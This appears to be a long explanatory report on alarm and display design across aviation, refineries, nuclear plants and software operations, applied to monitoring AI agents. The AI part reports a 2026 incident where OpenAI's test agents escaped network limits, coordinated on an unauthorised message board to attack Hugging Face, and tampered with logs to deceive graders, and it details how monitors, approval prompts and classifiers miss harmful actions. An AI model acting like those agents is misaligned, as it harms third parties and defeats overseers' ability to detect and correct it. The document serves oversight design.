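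The rule also limits how crews can silence alerts. If an alert malfunctions and interferes with flying, the crew must be able to suppress it, but the control must not be so easy to reach that they could use it by accident or reflex. Once the alert is suppressed, the cockpit must clearly show that it is off. The anaesthetist in Adelaide who missed alarms he had silenced had neither of these protections.

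Manufacturers must assess what happens if an alert fails as well as if it works. The FAA asks them to consider the loss of the whole alerting system, and the loss of a single alert when the condition it should report occurs, as happened to the Spanair crew.

The cockpit alerting rule is binding, but the circulars are advice on how to comply. The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays*, a draft revision of the display circular, describes conformity as voluntary, and manufacturers can propose another way to meet the regulations.

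Most of the evidence behind the advice comes from experience. The FAA says it based the alerting guidance on its own and the industry's work in certifying aircraft. According to the FAA, a manufacturer that wants to arrange the main flight instruments differently normally has to offer well-founded research or a record of service use. Manufacturers that keep the standard arrangement do not have to justify it again. This is sensible, because every pilot has trained on that arrangement and a change would bring its own risks, but it makes the arrangement's continued use only weak evidence that it is the best one.

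### An alarm budget for refineries

Refineries and chemical plants mostly follow industry bodies' standards, although a safety regulator may treat these as good practice. The best known alarm standard is EEMUA 191, a guide that a British association of equipment users first published in 1999. The International Society of Automation published ISA-18.2 in 2009, and IEC 62682 is an international standard with much the same content.

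Under ISA-18.2, engineers should test every proposed alarm against the standard's definition by recording the likely cause, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do, and how much time there is to do it. If they cannot name an action, the condition does not qualify as an alarm. The tank's alarm at 90% would pass, since the operator has ten minutes to close the valve, but a message that a transfer has started would fail because it calls for no action.

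EEMUA 191 also gives a target for the alarm rate. An average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes over a long period of steady operation is very likely to be acceptable. One every five minutes is manageable, one every two is probably too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. The target works out to fewer than 72 alarms per operator in a twelve-hour shift. Nurses in the Dutch intensive care units received alarms at more than twice that rate from one kind of device.

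A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the target for the average alarm rate even if all of them arrive in the same hour, at a rate of 24 every ten minutes. ISA-18.2 therefore also recommends that alarm floods take up less than about 1% of the time, or 7.2 hours in a 30-day month. The busiest hours that the Honeywell-led consortium found added up to about the same time, so a plant could have such hours every month and still come close to meeting the limit. A limit on the worst ten minutes is a better safeguard, and EEMUA 191 treats more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as definitely excessive.

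These targets are rules of thumb. ISA-18.2 describes its figures as approximate because the acceptable rate depends on the process, the operator's skill and the screens. An engineer can reach any target by deleting useful alarms, and ISA-18.2 warns that a low rate alone does not make an alarm system good.

When every alarm must require an action, some information no longer qualifies as an alarm. Operators still need much of it, so it has to be shown elsewhere. ISA-101, the same society's 2015 standard on operator displays, describes a hierarchy for it, with an overview of the operator's whole area at the top, followed by pages for controlling each unit, pages with more detail, and diagnostic pages. The newer screens at NOVA's ethylene plant had a similar structure, so the experiment there gives the hierarchy limited support.

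### Engineers who do not watch

Software companies have moved furthest from permanent displays. *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer et al., 2016) describes how Google's engineers take turns being on call, doing other work or sleeping until an alert, or "page", reaches them. According to its chapter on monitoring, Google avoids any arrangement that requires someone to watch a screen for problems. Software can compare thousands of values with their limits, and engineers' time is better spent improving the service.

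The book still recommends a dashboard for each service, normally showing how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the service is to its capacity. But engineers open it after being paged or when investigating a trend, so in this debate's terms it is an on-demand display. Less urgent problems become tickets, which somebody handles within days, and the rest stays in logs.

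Google's limit on pages is far stricter than the refineries' limit on alarms. *Site Reliability Engineering* estimates that an incident takes six hours on average, including diagnosis, repair and a written review. It therefore sets a maximum of two incidents per twelve-hour shift, compared with 72 alarms under the EEMUA 191 target.

The two fields also expect different things of the person who responds. Refinery engineers decide in advance what the operator should do about each alarm. At Google, a page should require thought, and if the response is always the same, the engineers should automate it. A refinery cannot always automate the response, because someone may have to walk to a valve or an automatic action at the wrong moment could be dangerous.

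Google's approach also partly addresses silent failure. Besides taking measurements inside a service, its engineers use programs that send requests from outside, as a customer would, and check the replies. These test the whole path, as a good heartbeat does. But a sleeping engineer will not notice if the paging system itself fails, so this approach needs a separate check on that system even more than a staffed control room does.

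The book reports what worked at one company, without a controlled comparison. It also describes services that can tolerate some failure. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month without breaking that promise. Engineers can also usually undo a faulty software change, unlike an explosion.

### How a value earns a permanent place

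| | Always in view | On demand or part of the time | What may interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The state of about five safety functions | Detailed values and trends | Abnormal conditions that need attention or action |
| Aviation | Main flight values, and engine values for thrust | Values that meet the part-time conditions | Conditions the crew must know about, in three levels |
| Process industry | An overview of the operator's area | Pages for units, details and diagnosis | Conditions with a defined operator action |
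| Software at Google | No required value | Dashboards and logs | Urgent problems that need human thought |

These differences largely follow from the work. Pilots may have to fly by hand at any moment, so the values needed for that stay in view. A nuclear crew has thousands of measurements and must recognise rare combinations of faults, which favours a few summaries of whether the plant is still safe. A refinery operator runs a large area where many faults develop slowly, and an overview can reveal them before an alarm does. An engineer on call has no screen in view for most of the shift, so a permanent display would help only if the company paid somebody to watch it.

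The FAA's rules are the most useful for deciding what to display and when to sound an alarm, because they set opposite defaults for the two. A required value stays on the screen unless the manufacturer shows that it can be removed safely, while a condition triggers an alarm only if the crew needs to know about it. This makes sense because an unnecessary alarm usually does more harm than an unnecessary gauge. But screen space is limited, so the first rule works only if the list of required values is short.

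Copying one field's practice into another can be dangerous if the conditions differ. Google's book gives five minutes as a typical response time for a page about a service that customers use directly. The tank's alarm sounds ten minutes before the overflow, so an on-call operator who took five minutes to respond would use half of that time before starting to look for the cause.

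## What is known about people monitoring AI agents

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out using other software. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent's two main parts: a large language model that interprets the goal and makes the plan, and an "action layer" that lets the model run code, edit files or use websites. Unlike a tank's automatic controller, which uses the same method every day, an agent can choose a new method for each task and change it halfway through. Its overseer therefore has to judge the method as well as the result.

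Research on how people monitor AI agents is recent and limited. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, most earlier work on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. No experiment described here compares a live view of an agent's work with alerts alone, so there is only indirect evidence about which works better for AI agents.

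### What an overseer can see

An overseer can look at an agent's plan, actions, written reasoning and results. The record of actions is mostly tool calls, the model's instructions to other programs. Some systems also have an automated monitor that scores each action for risk, and some stop the agent until a person approves the next step. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that use ordinary graphical interfaces, mentions both pop-up notifications and split screens on which a person can follow the agent and confirm or reject its actions. The split screen is a continuous display, the pop-up works like an alarm, and a stored record is available on demand.

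A tool call shows what the agent tried to do but not whether it succeeded, just as the light at Three Mile Island showed the command to the valve but not whether the valve had closed. Written reasoning is weaker evidence because it is the model's own account. Passi and Singh warn that such accounts can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Agents also produce too much text for the people monitoring them to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

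The person overseeing an agent may not be the one using it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who look for recurring faults in aggregate data, and compliance staff who enforce rules and contracts. Experiments have mostly studied users, who know what they asked for and can inspect the result. Security staff responsible for hundreds of agents don't know what each agent was asked to do and can't inspect each result.

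### Checking an agent's method in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory's team runs the agents under set conditions and examines the outputs and records afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged the results across the flies. Its answer was within the permitted tolerance, but the record showed that it had used only one fly, whose speed happened to be close to the group's average. Neither an alarm set on the answer nor a display of it would have revealed the error.

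The team's lead researcher also had a quick check for another task, in which an agent labeled each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground. He looked at a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they did not, something had gone wrong early in the analysis. This check could miss some faults. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooked the difference would shift every label by one video frame, but the graph would still look plausible.

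Users can also limit an agent before it starts, which Passi and Singh call steering. They can restrict the folders it can open, cap its computing time, or require approval for certain actions. Steering prevents only problems the user foresaw, a limitation it shares with alarms.

These cases come from specialists who were testing agents and knew what a sound method looked like. They show what checking only the output can miss, but not how often that happens.

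### Errors with and without a warning

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people catch errors that no system reports. Participants were 36 people asked to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

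They readily dealt with the errors that the checks reported, but they could not move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Apparently, a passed check gave them a reason to stop looking, like the full green bar in the Iowa car simulator.

The 39% depends heavily on the tasks, since the rate ranged from 8% on one to 75% on another. It also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions turned out. Practice may explain part of that rise.

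A reported error did not make people more careful for long. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The researchers also looked for signs of careful checking in people's behaviour. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time they spent on silent errors they fixed, compared with 43% for those they missed. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish the two. An employer who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake careful reviewers for idle ones.

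### Watching an agent use the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, the first of which gave users a live view of the agent. The researchers' system, Magentic-UI, shows the agent's browser next to a running text record and asks for approval before actions the user could not undo. Twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at the same time. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 gave a wrong result.

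One task was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three users noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Two of the twelve users noticed this, one because the system alerted them and the other because they happened to be watching the live view at the right moment.

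Another user ordered a pizza with side dishes. The text record listed three items as added to the cart, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two.

Most of the twelve people in the first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else and review its work later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of summary of finished work on twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked each claim to a screenshot, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest to review, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks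 were.

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible sequence of steps without showing that the agent carried out one of them badly. An overview of an agent's activity can therefore increase trust without helping people find errors.

The last study, again with twelve people, tested an interface based on these results. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

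### Approval requests

An approval request is an alarm that stops the work until somebody answers it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users to approve each action by default. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people used it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let all actions go ahead automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that by about 750 sessions, that share was above 40%, and users were interrupting the agent in 9% of turns, up from about 5%.

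Experienced users seem to move from approving every action to stepping in when they see a reason. This does not necessarily mean they pay closer attention, since an interruption may just add an instruction rather than stop a mistake. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a text by Anthropic published in The Greek Courier, adds that some of these users may only be changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

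Later data suggest that many people approve requests out of habit, which critics call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone is weak evidence of habit. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, much as anaesthetists in Adelaide silenced their monitors.

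A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know that this was the point of the study. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. After that many harmless requests, the chance that the next one mattered must have seemed very small.

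Anthropic then gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier reviews each action and blocks those it considers risky. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Adding the testers as a backup to the classifier would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

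The experiment probably underestimates careful users, because the testers worked in a test environment where a destructive command could not harm anything of their own. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, so readers cannot calculate the positive predictive value of the classifier's alarms.

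Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in experience or in their work.

Auto mode is management by exception. When the system blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to manual approval. This follows the rule in Google's handbook that engineers should automate any alert whose response is always the same.

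Another remedy may be to ask people to make a few large decisions, which may get more thought than many small ones. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single actions. They may have stronger preferences about plans, but they evidently don't approve them by reflex.

### Do agents push people out of oversight?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Agents produce more material than a person can review and ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. People also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents to treat approvals as success, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that are quick to skim.

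The evidence for these steps differs in strength. Studies of coding and web agents support the claims about volume and habitual approval. The claim about lost skill rests mostly on research into older automation, people's own reports, and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues describe the effect on training as a potential feedback loop, but nobody has measured this effect in deployed agents.

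Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If using agents erodes programming skill, oversight will therefore probably get worse. People with more experience of agents were no worse at finding the errors, but this is weak evidence against that argument because the study measured experience by self-report and did not follow anyone over time.

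Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The second is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that no screen can prevent fatigue in a long session or supply knowledge a reviewer lacks. The third is that better-behaved agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this assumes future advances, and that flexible systems will always fail sometimes.

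Auto mode is another response, which relieves people of the part of the job they do badly by removing most of the approval requests they come to grant out of habit. But people then make decisions less often, and the experiments on complacency suggest that people supervising consistent automation will miss many of its failures. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether reviewers still catch them. Anthropic's experiment did this once for each tester. A company that did it regularly would learn how well its own reviewers perform, which it cannot learn from an approval rate.

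Much of the advice on overseeing agents still comes from other fields. Research on refineries and cruise control provides the evidence that a graph reveals a slow drift before an alarm sounds, and that drivers rely on automation more appropriately when they can see how close it is to its limits. Gaube and colleagues give reasons for caution in applying such findings to AI, including that AI systems are opaque and their performance can change over time. A more basic difference is that a new task for an agent often has no normal value for comparison, whereas a tank has a normal level, so an operator can see that 70% is odd.

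### Proposed displays that nobody has tested with users

Some designers want the display to adjust its alerts to the person watching. In a simulation by Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, one person supervises four delivery drones, each with eight values such as battery level and wind speed. A program learns when to highlight a value by trying to keep a penalty as low as possible:

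penalty = sum of (importance × difference between the true value and what the user believes) + 500 × number of highlights

Suppose a rotor has failed and the user believes it is working. A rotor has an importance of 100 and is either on (1) or off (0), so the mistake adds 100 to the penalty at every time step. A highlight adds 500. If the user looks at the highlight immediately, it is worth showing only if the mistake would otherwise last more than five steps.

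The program often highlighted critical situations or large gaps in the user's knowledge, but it sometimes didn't highlight a value when that would probably have helped. These observations are preliminary, and both the drones and the user were simulated. The simulation of where the user looks is based on earlier data from real people, but Klößner and colleagues have not yet tested the highlighting on anyone. They also assume that a user who looks at a value once knows it, so the program would stop highlighting a failed rotor even if the user had looked at it and misread it. The system that muted alarms by tracking students' eyes had the same weakness.

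Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose adjusting alerts to the operator's workload. Their example is a submarine technician who runs the combat system and also reviews cybersecurity alerts and an AI system's written reasoning about them. The system would estimate the technician's workload from the submarine's own data. It would treat more than 15 nearby vessels, or three manoeuvres in an hour, as a high load and hold back minor alerts. Active outside communications would lower the alert threshold again, because they make an attack more likely.

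The design addresses the problem of too many false alerts. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. On those figures, a team handles about 1,480 alerts a day and only about 760 are real, so it could handle every real alert if it could tell which ones were real.

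But nobody has tested the design with operators. Conklin and colleagues call its central claim, that such data predict how well people review alerts, a hypothesis. They also recognise that hiding alerts from a busy technician could encourage blind trust in the system, so they would keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make the technician review a sample.

### How long OpenAI took to notice its own agents

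In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack began in earnest on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, a week after the peak, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

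A security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, 23 days before the company identified its agents as the source. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic made one of OpenAI's internal services unavailable, and monitoring raised an alert the next day.

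Unlike the Ohio grid operators, OpenAI had alarms that worked, but nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, too late to prevent anything, an internal tool at OpenAI reported unusual activity involving identities and access, and within a day the company had traced the attack to itself.

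Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a talk by OpenAI staff at a security conference. After its internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel its access credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. According to Willison, this was how OpenAI discovered its role in the attack.

The agents also left detailed records. Three investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. If agents posted 10,000 messages on such a board, for example, a person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 28 hours to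 look at them all. A live view of that many messages would be of little use unless something summarised them or selected the important ones.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that safeguards already used on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a suitable detector but had not applied it effectively to its own research. However, OpenAI made that judgement after it knew what the detector had to find. The judgement also does not show how many false alarms the safeguards would raise in a research setting, where agents may attack test systems on purpose. The company also plans more automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents. The centralised process addresses the failure of June and early July more directly, because a new alert helps only if someone is responsible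 for following it up.

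## Designing a monitoring dashboard for AI agents

Existing dashboards for AI agents mostly show whether the agents are getting their work done. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they usually show which agents are running, idle or failed, what each is working on, and notifications of repeated failures, excessive retries or sudden rises in cost. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) presents charts of the agents' states and of how often people step in, as a way to manage thousands of agents at once. An agent copying passwords without permission could appear to be running normally on either dashboard.

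A safety dashboard needs different information. Nobody has tested a complete one, so this allocation is a proposal that relies on evidence from other fields and a few recent incidents:

| Information | Where it appears | What interrupts a person | What happens automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and coverage of the monitoring | Always visible | Monitoring stops or coverage falls | Unmonitored agents pause |
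| Number of agents and their permissions | Always visible, as a few totals | An agent gains a permission nobody planned | Nothing |
| Slow-moving rates, such as blocked actions | Graph on the overview | A steep or lasting rise | Nothing |
| Single severe events | Nowhere until one happens | Every event | The system blocks the action or stops the agent |
| Full logs | On demand | Nothing | Recording |

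### Health and coverage of the monitoring

The case for a permanent display is strongest here, as the Ohio blackout showed. But a heartbeat alone is not enough for AI agents, because a monitor can work perfectly on the agents it covers while others run without it. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding. The attack came from a research evaluation, so a heartbeat on the coding monitor would have looked normal throughout.

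The dashboard should show coverage, the share of running agents whose actions reach a monitor. The number of running agents has to come from an independent source, such as the system that assigns computing time. If 10,000 agents are running and 600 send the monitor nothing, coverage is 94%. The monitor's own list would contain only the other 9,400, so coverage calculated from that list would be 100%.

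OpenAI now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools, and is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A probe could try a harmless but forbidden action from inside an ordinary agent's environment and check that an alert reaches the reviewer's screen.

A fall in coverage should set off an alarm, as a missing heartbeat would. Pausing unmonitored agents is a sensible default if they can do something irreversible, but a brief network fault could then stop hundreds of agents that were doing nothing wrong.

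### Agents and their permissions

A reviewer should be able to see how many agents are running and how many of them can reach the internet, spend money or change live systems. The evidence for this is indirect. These totals change slowly, so a reviewer can check them infrequently, and nuclear control rooms use a similarly short list of safety functions. The totals also have expected values, unlike most information about agents. If no agent in a test should have internet access, a count of three indicates a problem whatever the agents are working on.

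The display has to show what agents can do, which may differ from what their settings allow. The agents in OpenAI's evaluation had no direct internet access, but they could get online by exploiting shared services. A display based on the setting would have shown "no internet access" during the attack, as misleading as the valve light at Three Mile Island. A probe that tries to reach an outside address would have been a better source for the display.

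Permissions can also widen gradually. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed it to run any shell command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. The share of users who had written rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. No single change of this kind would justify an alarm, but a company that continuously displayed the total could notice the trend.

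### Slow-moving rates

Blocked actions are too common to report one at a time. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, according to Anthropic. But a change in the rate can still be important. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed one of the responsible model's training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task as training went on.

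The experiment with NOVA's operators suggests that a graph suits this kind of drift, but the graph must show mild and serious events separately. OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, while the rate of the more serious kind rose sharply. If serious messages rose from 2 to 20 out of 100 unauthorised messages a day, for example, a graph of the total would not show the change.

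More blocks may mean that agents are behaving worse, that more agents are running, or that somebody has made the monitor stricter. The graph should therefore show blocks per thousand actions and mark every change to the monitor. A falling rate may mean that agents are behaving better, or that they have started to misbehave in ways the monitor does not detect. Regular planted tests would help, since a monitor that begins to miss them has become less sensitive.

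One look a day is enough to catch a drift that takes weeks. Scheduling a named person to check the graph each day might therefore work as well as keeping it permanently on the screen, which is useful mainly in case the drift is faster than expected.

### Single severe events

An agent can delete a database or send private data to an outside address in a single step. A graph gives no warning, and even an alarm may come too late. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, which is soon enough to investigate a deletion but too late to prevent it.

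Preventing a harmful action requires a check before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without review. Most of the riskier actions go to a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower classifier re-examines whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

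The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its user's authorisation, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

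When an alert reaches a person, its effect depends on what happens if that person is unsure. On-call staff at OpenAI saw the alert of 27 June and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been ample time, but the June alert came even earlier and did not stop the agents.

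An automatic stop can do damage too, for instance if it interrupts an agent halfway through moving a database. Blocking a single action, as auto mode does first, is milder. If it keeps blocking actions and no user is there to take over, auto mode ends the process. Only a few events should stop an agent immediately, including attempts to switch off logging or to change the agent's own permissions, because either change would weaken every other safeguard.

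### Full logs

The dashboard should keep logs in the background until somebody has a question. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites a finding by Fernandes and others that long records of a model's reasoning can make people perform worse and misjudge how well they did. Users studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had similar trouble with a detailed record. An alert should therefore open the log at the relevant action, with the surrounding steps available.

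Investigators still need the complete records, since OpenAI discovered the rising rates by reviewing old ones. The agents must not be able to alter these records. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to deceive an automated grader, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

### An alert budget

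How strict a monitor should be depends on how many people are available to answer it. All the numbers in this example are invented. A company runs 10,000 agents, each taking 50 actions an hour, which makes 500,000 actions an hour. One action in a million is harmful, or 12 a day. A reviewer needs five minutes for each alert. The company can choose between two settings for its monitor:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
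|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions that raise an alert | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Harmful actions caught | 95% | 70% |
| Alerts an hour | About 500 | About 5 |
| Reviewers needed at any time | About 42 | Less than one |
| Alerts that are real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 15 |
| Harmful actions missed | 0.6 a day | 3.6 a day |

Each day, the sensitive setting catches three more harmful actions and takes about 990 more hours of review, or 330 hours for each additional action caught. That might be worthwhile if a harmful action could expose millions of customers' records, but not if it usually damages a file that has a backup.

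This comparison assumes that reviewers recognise every real alert, but they probably will not when 999 of every 1,000 alerts are false, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests. The monitor flags 11.4 harmful actions a day for review at the sensitive setting and 8.4 at the strict one. If reviewers at the strict setting recognised all 8.4, those at the sensitive setting would have to recognise at least 74% of theirs to stop as many. If they recognised only half, the company would pay for 42 reviewers and stop fewer harmful actions than one reviewer could at the strict setting.

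Automatic pauses don't remove the problem. Suppose the company chose the sensitive setting, hired only ten reviewers and paused an agent whenever nobody had cleared its alert within 30 minutes. The reviewers could clear 120 alerts an hour, and the other 380 would lead to pauses. In just over a day, there would be as many pauses as agents.

Anthropic's measured false-alarm rate of 0.4% is four times that of the sensitive setting. At 500,000 actions an hour, it would produce 2,000 false alarms and require about 167 reviewers. Auto mode can operate at that rate because a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once and involves no person. The real rate per action would depend on how many actions need the check.

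### Why totals would not reveal the missed actions

Displaying totals would not make up for what the strict setting misses. When the monitor classifies a harmful action as harmless, it raises no alert, and the action is just one more in a daily count of 12 million ordinary actions.

Even a doubling of harmful actions would be hard to see in the alert totals. The strict setting would produce about 137 alerts a day instead of 128, and random variation typically moves the daily count by about 11 in either direction, so the increase would take roughly a week to stand out. Repeated attempts by one agent are easier to see. If an agent made 20 blocked attempts in an hour, the hourly count would jump from about 5 to 25.

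Checking random actions would not help much either. About one action in 3.3 million is a harmful one that the strict setting has missed. At five minutes per action, reviewers would need almost 280,000 hours on average to find one. They would do better to sample actions that the monitor nearly flagged, or actions that could do the most damage. An independent record, such as the network's own log of what left the company, could reveal some of the harmful actions that this sampling misses.

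### Where the comparison with plants and aircraft fails

People who supervise agents have the same limits of attention as people who supervise refineries, so the comparison holds better for the operators than for the systems they supervise.

Nuclear regulators can list five functions that keep a reactor safe, but no such list exists for AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed the literature. NIST (2026) describes repeated calls for guidance on how to do this monitoring. A company that permanently displays five numbers is therefore partly guessing which five matter. It should expect to change them, although operators benefit from displays that stay the same.

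Agents also have no equivalent of conservation of mass, because no law of nature determines how many files an agent should open. The nearest substitute is to compare two independent records. If the agents' logs show 2 gigabytes sent out of the company but network measurements show 5, the other 3 need an explanation. But the size of the gap doesn't reliably show how serious the harm is, since a stolen password may take up only a few bytes.

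The difference in speed between AI agents and industrial plants is partly one of degree, because plants also have automatic shutdowns for faults that develop too fast for an operator. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective for agents that work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another. Engineers can design a safe shutdown for a refinery in advance because they know the plant, but an agent may face a new situation each time, and some of its actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

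AI agents differ most from other monitored equipment in that they can explain and defend their actions, whereas even a faulty pressure gauge only gives a wrong reading. Anthropic hides an agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe. Adding both the messages and tool results together made the classifier worse at judging agents that had exceeded their authority.

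OpenAI's monitors read the models' reasoning. In its investigation, OpenAI found that models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive the graders, so this text is worth checking. Checking actions can catch an agent that hides its purpose, and checking reasoning can catch a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps. Neither works well against an agent that hides its purpose and also acts through harmless-looking steps. This suggests that a reviewer's screen should show the agent's actions first and provide its explanation on request, labelled as the agent's own.

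### What European rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems (*Article 14*, European Commission, consolidated text). The duty depends mainly on how a system is used, so many agents that write software or browse the web will fall outside it.

Providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as appropriate, the people responsible must be able to do the following:

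- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

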